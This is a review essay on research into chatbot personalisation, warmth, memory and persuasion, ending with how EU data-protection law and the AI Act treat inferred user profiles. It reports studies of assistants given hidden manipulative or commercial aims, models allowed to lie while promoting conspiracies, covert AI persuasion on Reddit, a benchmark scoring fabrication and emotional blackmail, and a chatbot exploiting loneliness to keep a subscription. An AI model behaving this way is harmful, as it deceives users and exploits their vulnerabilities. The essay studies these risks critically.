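Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed people for longer and separately varied how much the chatbot acted like a friend and whether it remembered earlier conversations. They recruited 2,028 British adults, who talked to a version of Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

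To control the chatbot's warmth, the researchers found a direction *v* in the model's activations that corresponds to relationship-seeking, meaning humour, claims of feelings and interest in the user's life. They added λ*v* to the activations, with λ ranging from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm). Participants could not talk the model out of this setting as easily as they could an instruction in the prompt.

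| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold | Memory compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was (0–100) | +7.4 | No significant effect |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool (0–100) | +14.5 | +3.0 |
| Impression that AI is conscious (0–100) | +11.0 | +4.5 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Participants noticed the memory, rating the chatbot's knowledge of them at 84 out of 100 with it and 33 without, but it changed little else. Participants whose chatbot had no memory also rated warm versions as 13 points more personalised than cold ones, so part of what feels like being known may be friendliness. *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a stress chatbot, fits this pattern. Only users whose chatbot had a memory based on data from a wearable device praised its memory or use of data, but the two groups' ratings of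 feeling understood did not differ significantly.

A single session would have misrepresented the effects of warmth. People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on the first day, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth session. But people with warm versions were sadder when the conversations ended, by an average of 6 points over the month, and this gap widened with time. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Moderate warmth, around λ = 0.5, was the most appealing. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28.

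Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" growing while "liking" declines, a pattern known from research on addiction. They classified 23 per cent of participants as wanting the chatbot more and liking it less. About 25 per cent would have fallen into this category if both ratings had moved up or down at random, so the figure should not be read as the share of people who became dependent. The comparison between groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who had a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person showed the pattern, although the test was one-sided and not very strong (*p* = 0.025).

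Over four weeks of conversation, neither the chatbot's warmth nor its memory detectably improved people's well-being. People who discussed their emotions ended up slightly worse off than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than people who had talked to the chatbot only once, so the researchers suspect a missed benefit more than a direct harm. That comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the four-week and one-conversation studies.

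### What users prefer when they can compare

Those trials gave each person one version. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 530 people from 52 countries compare four versions side by side without knowing which was which. The participants had all rated AI answers two years earlier, and the researchers used those ratings for personalisation. The first version was an ordinary small Llama model. The second had further training on everyone's pooled ratings. The third had the same kind of training plus a short code, learned from each person's ratings, that adjusted the model to them. The fourth had a profile of the user in its prompt.

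| Version | Chosen after the first answer | Rating after the conversation, compared with the ordinary model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the user's own ratings as well | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | – |
| Profile in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on pooled ratings accounted for about three-quarters of the best version's gain. Fitting the model to the individual added only 1.5 points, though this difference was significant.

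The poor result for the profile in the prompt matters because commercial assistants mostly personalise this way. But much of it came from the shorter answers that the versions with a profile wrote. Each extra 100 characters in the first answer multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. When the researchers allowed for length, the profile's disadvantage was no longer significant in people's choices and rankings. Larger models might also use a profile better, and these profiles described demographics and preferences about AI more than psychology.

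Users' ratings rose with sycophancy and relationship-seeking as well as with useful detail. On ten-point scales, the trained versions scored 0.46 higher for specific content, 0.50 higher for sycophancy and 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking. Multiplying each increase by the rating points associated with one point on that scale gives rough contributions of 2.2 points for specific content, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. These are correlations, but they suggest that people valued useful detail most and that flattery also raised ratings.

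Participants gave methods that rely on what users deliberately say or rate an average acceptability score of 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer things about users. Profiling psychological characteristics and using bodily signals were among the least acceptable methods. Ingrid might well accept an assistant that asked what she cared about but object to one that inferred it from her chats, even if both reached the same conclusion.

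Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant and choose a favourite from the four versions. When GPT-4o held its own conversations with them, it picked the real person's favourite 32 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for random guessing, though it did reproduce the participants' overall ranking. Simulated users can therefore help compare models on average, but they are poor evidence of how a particular person will react to personalisation.

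### Following advice without feeling better

People could prefer a personalised assistant and still ignore its advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Participants discussed a problem with health, work or relationships or, in the control group, hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem reported following the advice.

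That figure is less remarkable given that 59.5 per cent of the hobby group also reported following advice. Apparently, many people say yes when asked whether they followed advice from a pleasant chat. The difference of 16 percentage points is a better measure of the effect of discussing a personal problem, though it still relies on self-reports.

For half of those with a problem, the model also received their demographics, their questionnaire answers and what they had written about the problem. This raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent, or about one extra person in 24. Akbulut and colleagues found the opposite on the first day of their trial, but they asked people immediately whether they would act on the advice, whereas this study asked weeks later whether they had. The information given to the models also differed. Facts about Ingrid's rent and contract would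 make advice on resigning more practical, while a description of her personality might not.

Well-being hardly changed. Talking about a problem left people feeling slightly worse than talking about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared after two to three weeks. By then, personalisation had improved well-being by 0.05 on a combined score, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.08, but people who had received personalised advice felt no better than those who had chatted about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues think the personal information may have reduced the negative effect of dwelling on a problem without adding a real benefit. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so it can't show whether both kinds of conversation helped a little or neither did.

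More than 60 per cent of people followed advice that a grading model rated as high-stakes. The researchers worry that users don't become more careful when more depends on the answer. They may be right, but following high-stakes advice is sensible if the advice is good. The study also had a filter that replaced harmful messages before participants saw them, which would have been needed for about 1 per cent of participants. An ordinary assistant might have no such filter, and a wrong profile of the user could make its advice worse while the personal details still made people more likely to follow it.

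### Loss of autonomy in real conversations

Trials with paid volunteers and set topics can miss what people do when they are alone with a real problem. Besides the conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million ordinary Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for the same risks to users' beliefs, moral judgements and personal decisions. The researchers call these risks "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what happened to the user afterwards. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

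Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant confirmed delusions or made things up, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but under 1 per cent of those on software. In some conversations, users asked the assistant to word every message to a romantic partner and say when to send it, then came back for the next one.

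Signs that the harm had happened were rarer still. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in 0.018 per cent they seemed to have taken a step that did not fit their values. The true rates could be higher, because people who regret following advice may never return to tell the assistant.

These rates are for conversations, and it is hard to convert them into rates for people. If everyone has 200 conversations a year, a rate of 0.076 per cent means about 0.15 severe conversations per person. If each conversation were equally likely to be severe, about 14 per cent of people would have at least one severe conversation in a year. If each affected person had 50, only 0.3 per cent of people would be affected, but much more seriously. The researchers analysed each conversation separately to protect privacy, so we can't tell from their data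 how severe conversations are distributed among people.

The same limit hides slow changes. If Ingrid asked every week whether she should resign, each conversation might look like a reasonable request for advice. Only the whole series would show that she had stopped deciding anything without asking. Among conversations users rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people giving ratings may also have changed.

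None of this shows that personalisation caused the problem. Sharma and colleagues did not compare users with and without assistant memory, and people who already find decisions difficult may be the ones who ask for scripts. Their study is most useful for directing attention to personal conversations more than technical ones, and particularly to users who are in distress or treat the assistant as an authority.

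### How much five days or four weeks can reveal

A short trial can rule out large, immediate effects on the average user. The trials above make it unlikely that giving a chatbot a memory or a stated profile is enough to quickly make most people feel much closer to it or much happier.

Early trends are a poor guide to later ones, however. In the DeepMind trial, closeness rose by 0.15 points a day. At that rate, the average participant would reach the top of the scale in about three weeks, so the rise must slow, but five days of data can't show when. Over four weeks, the appeal of a warm chatbot faded and attachment grew, but it would take a longer study to show whether attachment fades too.

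Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose 2 per cent of users are especially susceptible, as in the simulation by Williams and colleagues. Each group in the DeepMind trial had about 330 people, so six or seven would be susceptible. If personalisation harmed each of those by one standard deviation, the group's average would move by 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers designed the trial to detect an effect of 0.30, 15 times as large. People in crisis are also less likely to sign up for a paid study and complete every session.

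The researchers did not retrain the assistant on participants' reactions during any of these trials. The assistant accumulated memories, but the model's objective stayed the same, so the trials could not show drift. None of the trials isolated the effect of an inferred profile either, which Akbulut and colleagues call an important gap. Inferred profiles contain more errors than stated ones, which could make their effects weaker or more harmful.

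A study can run for months and still miss gradual changes in the people taking part. *MemUse* (2026) had 40 people keep a diary with a chatbot between November 2025 and February 2026 and rate their satisfaction after each session. It chose one of seven memory settings at random for every session. This design is good for finding out which setting makes a session more satisfying. But each person experienced a mixture of settings, so if months of memory had made people more dependent, the change would have shown up under all seven settings alike. Researchers would have to keep the same people on the same version for months to detect it, and measure how they make decisions as well as how satisfied they are.

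## Testing whether a profile makes manipulation more effective

None of the assistants in those trials had instructions to change anyone's mind. Suppose an operator earned commission on an investment fund with high fees and wanted Ingrid to put her £40,000 into it. Its assistant could give every user the same sales pitch, or it could find "upset by losses" in her profile and tell her that people who felt sick about their pensions in March sleep well with this fund. Many researchers fear that the second pitch would work far better, because it uses a known weakness that the first would exploit only by chance.

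To test this, researchers have to compare a tailored message with a good untailored one. If *E* is the average change relative to people who received no message, the profile contributes

*E*(tailored) − *E*(generic).

A large *E*(tailored) shows only that the system is persuasive. For example, Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4, given demographic details about its opponent, had 81.7 per cent higher odds than a human debater of increasing the opponent's agreement (reported in Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026, *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*). That figure combines the effect of the demographic details with the effect of replacing a human debater with GPT-4.

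Persuasion is also broader than manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them. A profile can help with either. "Since free mornings matter to you, look at part-time work" gives Ingrid a reason she can assess, whereas the line about March plays on her fear. Most experiments measure only how much people change their minds, so they provide indirect evidence about manipulation.

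### Personality targeting before chatbots

*Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz and colleagues, 2017) reported field experiments on Facebook in which ads that matched users' personalities got up to 40 per cent more clicks and up to 50 per cent more purchases than ads that did not. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson replied in 2018 that Facebook's delivery system had helped to decide who saw each ad. Because users were not randomly assigned to ads, those who saw the matching ads may have been more likely to buy anyway.

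The percentages also start from a low base, because few people who see an ad buy anything. If 2 people in 10,000 would have bought the product, a 50 per cent rise means one more buyer. That can be worth a lot to an advertiser with millions of viewers, but it gives them very little power over any one viewer.

Language models made it easier to write a different message for every type of person. In 2024 Matz and another group of colleagues had ChatGPT write messages to fit recipients' psychological profiles. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that these messages did better than untailored ones across four studies. But each was a single short message, whereas a chatbot can answer objections.

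### Nine minutes of argument with a chatbot

The largest test of conversational persuasion is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Conversations in which the model was trying to persuade them lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

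The researchers personalised the models by putting a participant's initial opinion and reasons for it into the prompt, by training models on conversations labelled with these and nine demographic and political details, or by using a reward model with the same information to choose the most promising reply. On average, personalisation moved people by an extra 0.43 points (95 per cent interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

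| Change to the model | Extra movement in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Personalisation | +0.43 |
| Ten times more computation in training | +1.59 |
| Telling it to give facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model trained for persuasion (open models) | +2.32 |

When told only to be as persuasive as possible, models shifted people's views by 8.34 points. Telling them to provide information raised this to 10.60. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of about 0.30 points, so the effect of personalisation was roughly equivalent to one and a half extra claims. Some psychological strategies did worse than the plain instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's moral values. But the models had no measurements of anyone's moral values, so this was not a fair test of what a values profile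 could do.

Other studies also suggest that tailoring adds little to political persuasion. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that tailored messages, or conversations with an AI, persuaded people much more than one generic message. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message, but they also found little benefit from tailoring. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found AI and human persuaders about equally effective, but it provides little evidence on tailoring because only one of its 12 estimates involved personalisation.

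AI has since become more persuasive than human experts. According to Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), models in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, and also got people to give more real money to charity. The trials by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that models persuade largely by supplying information, which they can do without knowing anything about the listener's personality.

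The information does not have to be true. In the same trials, the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Models allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and participants trusted AI more after talking to the versions that promoted the conspiracy. Telling the models to use only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting it. Someone who wanted to mislead Ingrid about the fund would probably gain more by letting the model invent the fund's past returns than by giving it her personality scores.

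### Donations, matched personalities and heartbeats

Politics may be a hard case for tailoring, because people already have opinions about it. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested tailoring on charitable giving instead. In two experiments with a total of 1,300 Americans, each participant read six short appeals for cancer charities and could donate some of a 10-cent bonus. The appeals were generic, tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, or deliberately tailored to somebody else.

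In the first experiment, tailored appeals raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, each tailored appeal received an average of 13.7 per cent of the bonus and each generic one 11.1 per cent, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. Readers in the second experiment rated the AI's tailored and generic appeals equally persuasive, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7, but rated those tailored to the wrong person lower, at 4.55.

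If a wrong match puts people off, errors in an inferred profile reduce its value to a manipulator. Suppose a correct match gains *a*, a wrong match loses the same amount, and the system is right with probability *p*. The average gain is

*pa* − (1 − *p*)*a* = (2*p* − 1)*a*.

In the study by Peters and colleagues, the covert assessor that interviewed people would place about 65 per cent of them on the correct side of average for a trait. If a wrong placement loses as much as a correct one gains, targeting people this way would achieve 30 per cent of the possible gain. The ordinary helpful assistant would place 54 per cent correctly and achieve 8 per cent of the gain. Real gains and losses may not be equal, and a system can leave people alone when it is unsure, but weak inference still makes targeting less effective.

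Advertising studies often don't test whether tailoring makes an ad more persuasive. Meguellati and colleagues asked 400 people to choose between ads written by a model and ads written by people, all tailored to particular personality traits. The choices split almost evenly, 51.1 to 48.9 per cent. This shows that a model can write tailored ads about as well as people can, but since there were no untailored ads to compare, it doesn't show whether tailoring helped. In a second study, with 800 people and no personality matching, the model's ads won 59.1 per cent of choices by using general appeals such as authority and popularity.

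An assistant could also change its own personality to resemble the user's. Eder and colleagues had 1,000 British adults spend three to five minutes discussing a controversial topic with GPT-5, which played either an extrovert or an introvert and argued for or against. Matching the user's personality did not make people change their opinions more, and introverts trusted the introverted version less than extroverts did.

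Whether the model shared the user's opinion had a larger effect. People rated a model that agreed with them as more trustworthy and more persuasive, but changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed. Ratings of persuasiveness are therefore poor evidence of persuasion, which is a reason to discount studies that measure only ratings. A five-minute conversation is too short to test whether a manipulator could gain someone's trust by agreeing with them for weeks and then exploit it.

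The most striking result on hidden adaptation comes from *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which had only 24 participants. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and had four spoken conversations with a chatbot that argued against their views. In two of these, the chatbot received data on their heart rate and pupil size. Before participants knew this, they rated its persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the data and 2.33 when it did not. Across all the conversations, including those held after the researchers told them, participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 53 per cent of conversations with the data and 26 per cent of conversations without it.

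The version without the data also lacked the instruction to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. The two versions also argued differently, with question marks in 68 per cent of replies with the data and 92 per cent without. Perhaps people found the more assertive chatbot more convincing. Giving the chatbot random numbers with the same instruction would show whether the heartbeat data mattered. Until somebody repeats the study that way with many more people, it gives a reason to investigate bodily signals but only a weak estimate of their effect.

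### When the assistant hides its aim

Concealment can make influence manipulative even without a profile. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

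Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political debate.

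The comparison doesn't mean that secrecy weakens an argument, because the covert chatbot had to wait for its topic to come up, while the open conversation was about nothing else. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosure directly and found that telling people a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect on all 60 political issues, by an estimated 2 points or more. A simpler label had little effect. The study used issues on which AI had already proved persuasive, so the reduction may be smaller elsewhere. Still, concealing the intention to persuade seems to increase persuasion by more than the 0.43 points that personalisation added in the larger trials.

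Hidden aims may be more effective when people come for advice. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed financial and emotional decisions with an AI assistant, and those whose assistant had a hidden manipulative objective shifted towards harmful options. According to *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), also giving the assistant explicit psychological strategies added little.

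Shen and colleagues ran a larger experiment of this kind, in which 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. For example, someone wondering whether to start investing might get an assistant with a secret commercial incentive, and the researchers would measure whether that person came to believe that investing more, even at high risk, is generally beneficial. A harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that people moved towards the belief it favoured. Some versions of the assistant had a profile of the user's values, personality and life goals, but this result pools them with versions that had none, so it measures only the effect of the incentive.

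A more direct clue about profiles comes from the same experiment, in which four models read each conversation and predicted how far the participant's belief would move. Their predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46. When the models were also given the participant's demographics, personality and values, the correlations were 0.41 to 0.45, and only one model clearly improved. The profile therefore added little once a model had read the conversation. A profile might still help a model choose the best argument beforehand, which the prediction task did not test.

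### Scoring manipulative behaviour

Testing a model on simulated users is cheaper than testing it on people. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with 1,000 scenarios. In each, a model plays an assistant with a hidden objective and talks for four turns to a simulated user, whose description includes psychological weaknesses. A judging model then reads the assistant's private reasoning and its replies, and scores 15 strategies from 0 to 10, including false urgency, fabrication and emotional blackmail.

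Of the 13 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had average total manipulation scores above 30 out of 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite having similar general abilities, so more capable models aren't necessarily more manipulative. Scores were among the highest in life planning and consumer advice, the two subjects Ingrid asked about.

These scores describe how models behave under such instructions, but their link to harm is much less certain. Yue and colleagues report a correlation of −0.89 between manipulation and the user's resistance, but GPT-4o both played the users and judged the conversations. Earlier, when Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o stand in for particular people, it predicted their preferences only slightly better than chance. The benchmark also doesn't compare an assistant that can see the user's weaknesses with one that can't, so it doesn't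 test whether a profile makes manipulation more effective.

Shen and colleagues checked several existing methods of detecting manipulation against changes in real people's beliefs. Only one score, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated significantly with the size of the change (0.14). Scores for deception or particular tactics had correlations close to zero. A calm conversation that leaves out the fund's fees may change Ingrid's beliefs much more than one full of crude tricks.

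### What the averages leave open

The personal data in these trials were much less detailed than what a long-term assistant can hold. Hackenburg and colleagues used opinions and demographics, and Caffier and colleagues used four broad characteristics. None of the experiments gave a persuader months of somebody's private conversations, with fears described in the person's own words. A sceptic can answer that people reveal what matters during the conversation itself, so even a persuader with no profile soon learns it. Ingrid, for example, would mention her fear of losses within minutes of being offered a fund. This is a good answer for a single long conversation, but it is weaker when the system can use the history to choose when to raise a subject, which the experiments did not test. A persuader with no history couldn't know to raise it late on a night when her pension has fallen.

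Political persuasion may also be a misleading guide to persuasion about private decisions. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Political persuaders often fail at the first step, which is also why the covert chatbot achieved so little in eight weeks. But Ingrid asks her assistant several times a week about resigning, so it already has her attention. She may have no settled view, and could act on its answer the next morning.

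In the British trial by Luettgau and colleagues, personal information made people slightly more likely to follow an assistant's advice. A sceptic could reply that this assistant was trying to help, and that advice suited to a person's circumstances deserves to be followed more often. Buyers can also compare prices, return goods and ask relatives for advice. In the studies by Sabour and colleagues and Shen and colleagues, where the aim was harmful, the hidden incentive had a clear effect, but neither study shows that a profile increased it. Private decisions therefore seem more exposed to manipulation than political opinions, but the main danger established so far is an assistant with a secret aim, whatever it knows about the user.

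As in the longer trials, a small average effect can also result from a large effect on a few people. The gain of 0.43 points could come entirely from 2 per cent of people moving by an extra 21.5 points (0.02 × 21.5 = 0.43). This would be hard to detect from the spread of the results, because belief changes in the study by Shen and colleagues had a standard deviation of about 22 points, and adding such a group would raise it only to 22.2.

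This is only a possibility, because the same average would fit many other patterns, including one in which tailoring works on some people and backfires on others. A system would also have to find the susceptible few, and inferred traits are a poor way to do it. However, simulations by Williams and colleagues showed that training can teach a model to single out such users when the conversation contains a clear enough cue. Researchers could settle the matter only by studying people who are likely to be vulnerable, and ethics limit how far they can go. Shen and colleagues deliberately avoided high-stakes harms and acknowledge that they may have underestimated the effects as a result.

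### Who might misuse a profile

A profile that adds little to the average political argument could still help someone with a narrower purpose. Most of the documented cases involve AI used without psychological profiles, or profiles used in ways that were not proven to be manipulative.

| Who | Possible misuse | What is documented |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Steering users towards longer use or towards products that pay the operator | Training on users' reactions has produced flattering assistants; there is no confirmed case of an operator exploiting individual profiles |
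| Advertisers | Reaching people when they are worried or lonely | Personality-matched ads on Facebook; OpenAI's use of memory to choose ads in some regions, but not targeting by personality |
| Fraudsters | Making a false friend, adviser or investment more believable | AI-built false identities, without evidence of psychological profiles |
| Employers | Judging who will accept less pay or is about to leave | No well-documented case involving an assistant's profiles |
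| States and extremist groups | Finding receptive people and adapting propaganda to them | AI-assisted influence operations and recruitment, without evidence of psychological profiles |

The evidence on false identities, influence operations and recruitment comes from reports collected in the AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). In one group of cases, people linked to a state used AI to invent applicants and get them hired as IT workers by Western companies.

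Researchers at the University of Zurich also persuaded people covertly, by posting AI-written comments in a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. They did not tell those users that they were part of an experiment. The experiment ended early amid accusations that it was unethical. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the tactics its AI agents used.

Tadepalli argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuaders, their effects should be visible by now, and finds no evidence of them. This is a serious objection to predictions of mass political influence, since a large shift would probably show up in elections and opinion polls. It applies less to private manipulation, because people who don't notice they are being manipulated won't report it. In research summarised by *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), people often failed to notice when an AI was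 manipulating them.

The small average effects are least reassuring about fraud. A political campaign needs to move many people a little, but a fraudster can succeed by deceiving 100 people out of 100,000. If profiles raised that number to 150, another 50 people could lose their savings, but the success rate would rise only from 0.10 to 0.15 per cent. None of these experiments was large enough to detect such a change.

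## What the law covers and where it leaves gaps

Tricking people out of their savings is a crime whether or not the fraudster has a profile of them. The law is less clear about what an ordinary operator may infer about its users and how it may act on those inferences. Three cases show how much the law covers. In the first, an assistant records that Ingrid "fears failure", much like an entry Dash and colleagues found in an assistant's memory of a real user. In the second, a companion chatbot uses her loneliness to keep her subscribed. In the third, an assistant misjudges her attitude to risk and gives her the wrong advice about her savings.

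Britain has kept a data protection law similar to the European Union's, but it has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Suppose Ingrid moves to Dublin, where the EU's rules would apply, or to Sacramento, where American rules would.

### An entry that reads "fears failure"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person, so it covers what an assistant infers about Ingrid as well as what she tells it. In 2017 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that even an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their preferences, reliability or behaviour. An assistant that reads Ingrid's chats and writes "fears failure" is therefore profiling her.

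Under the GDPR, profiling is legal if the operator has a lawful ground for it, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs Ingrid's. Even then, Article 15 lets her ask for a copy of her data, which should include the entry. Article 21 lets her object if the operator relies on its legitimate interests, and an objection to direct marketing always succeeds. Article 16 lets her have inaccurate data corrected.

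*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) treats a mistaken inference in an assistant's memory as a problem of accuracy under the GDPR. In its example, a user with a gluten allergy asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the assistant concludes that the user's allergy has gone. That mistake is easy to prove, but Ingrid would find it much harder to prove that "fears failure" is wrong, because the operator can reply that it recorded a fair interpretation of what she wrote. She could add her own statement to the record, and under Article 18 she could make the operator restrict its use of the entry while it checks whether the entry is accurate.

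The operator would also have difficulty, because Article 5 makes it responsible for demonstrating that its data are accurate. In the study by Peters and colleagues, personality scores inferred from ordinary chats correlated only weakly with questionnaire results, so such scores would be hard to defend as accurate.

These rights work best on entries that somebody can read. The GDPR probably also applies to the unsaved guesses in a model's activations, because processing doesn't have to involve storage, but someone who asked for a copy of them would get nothing.

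Compensation is also uncertain. The Austrian postal service calculated that a man had a strong affinity with a political party, and he sued over the upset this caused him. In 2023 the Court of Justice held in his case that a breach of the GDPR doesn't by itself entitle anyone to compensation. The claimant has to prove damage, although it doesn't have to be serious. Ingrid would need to show that "fears failure" had caused her a loss or distress.

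### When a trait counts as sensitive

Article 9 gives stronger protection to "special categories" of data, which reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, or concern health, sex life or sexual orientation. Genetic data and biometric identifiers are also on the list, but personality is not. An operator may process these special categories only under an exception, and the realistic one for a commercial assistant is explicit consent.

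The list covers more than it seems to because of a 2022 decision by the Court of Justice of the European Union, *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija*. Inside Privacy explains that a Lithuanian law required people who received public funds to declare their interests, including those of a spouse or partner, and that the declarations went online. A partner's name can reveal a person's sexual orientation. According to the law firm Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, the court held that data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information" about someone are special category data. In 2024 the court applied similar reasoning to orders for pharmacy medicines, even though a customer may be buying for someone else. Data can therefore fall into a special category even when the sensitive inference is only probable.

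No court has ruled on the entries in an assistant's memory, so the answers below are only the likely ones.

| Entry in the profile | Does Article 9 protect it? |
|---|---|
| "Takes medication for anxiety" | Yes, as health data |
| "Values tradition, at church every Sunday" | Almost certainly, because it reveals religion |
| "Hasn't slept properly since March, very anxious" | Probably, because it suggests something about health |
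| "Neuroticism: 4 out of 5" | Arguable, because the trait is linked to anxiety and depression but is not a diagnosis |
| "Ranks universalism high" | Arguable, if it suggests political or philosophical beliefs |
| "Fears failure" | Probably not by itself |
| "Upset by losses" | No |

Unless Article 9 is read broadly, an operator could avoid asking for explicit consent by recording a proxy instead of the sensitive fact. But a language model can infer something about health or politics from almost any long conversation, so a broad reading could make nearly all chat histories special category data. The category would then no longer separate data that needs extra protection from data that doesn't.

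Neither reading does much to protect an inference like "fears failure". The list covers characteristics for which people have often suffered discrimination, and it was not designed to cover traits that make someone easy to influence. Someone selling Ingrid a fund with high fees would probably find "upset by losses" more useful than her union membership, but only the union membership gets the stronger protection.

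The GDPR's existing text applies for now, but these rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published a package called the Digital Omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as an attempt to cut the cost of complying with the GDPR and other digital laws. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the existing definition of personal data, according to *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White), so the GDPR would still cover inferences about a user. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that month that the groups in the European Parliament were still far apart. The member states were also close to approving what critics call a blanket permission to train AI on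 personal data.

A Commission proposal could make profiles harder to study. Its original text would let companies refuse an access request that abuses the right of access for purposes other than data protection. Researchers who study donated ChatGPT histories depend on access requests, and a company might argue that requesting data for research is an abuse.

### Loneliness and the subscription

The Future of Privacy Forum describes how a user's dependence on a companion chatbot can produce revenue. The chatbot says it wants their connection to continue, and the user, who relies on it for support, keeps paying. Suppose Ingrid tries to cancel a €15 subscription after a lonely winter. The chatbot, which has "lonely, sister moved away" in its memory, replies that it would miss their evenings together.

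The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices. Harmful manipulation and harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities have been illegal since February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5 sets out what a regulator has to prove.

| Element | Ban on manipulation | Ban on exploiting vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
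| Effect on behaviour | Material distortion, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision, leading to a decision the person would not otherwise have made | Material distortion |
| Harm | Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | The same |

The distortion can be either the system's objective or its effect, so an operator can't escape simply by saying that nobody intended it.

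The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities probably doesn't help Ingrid. In its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission accepts that temporary unemployment or heavy debt can count as a specific social or economic situation, but it excludes loneliness because anyone can experience it. A fear of failure or of losses would presumably be excluded for the same reason.

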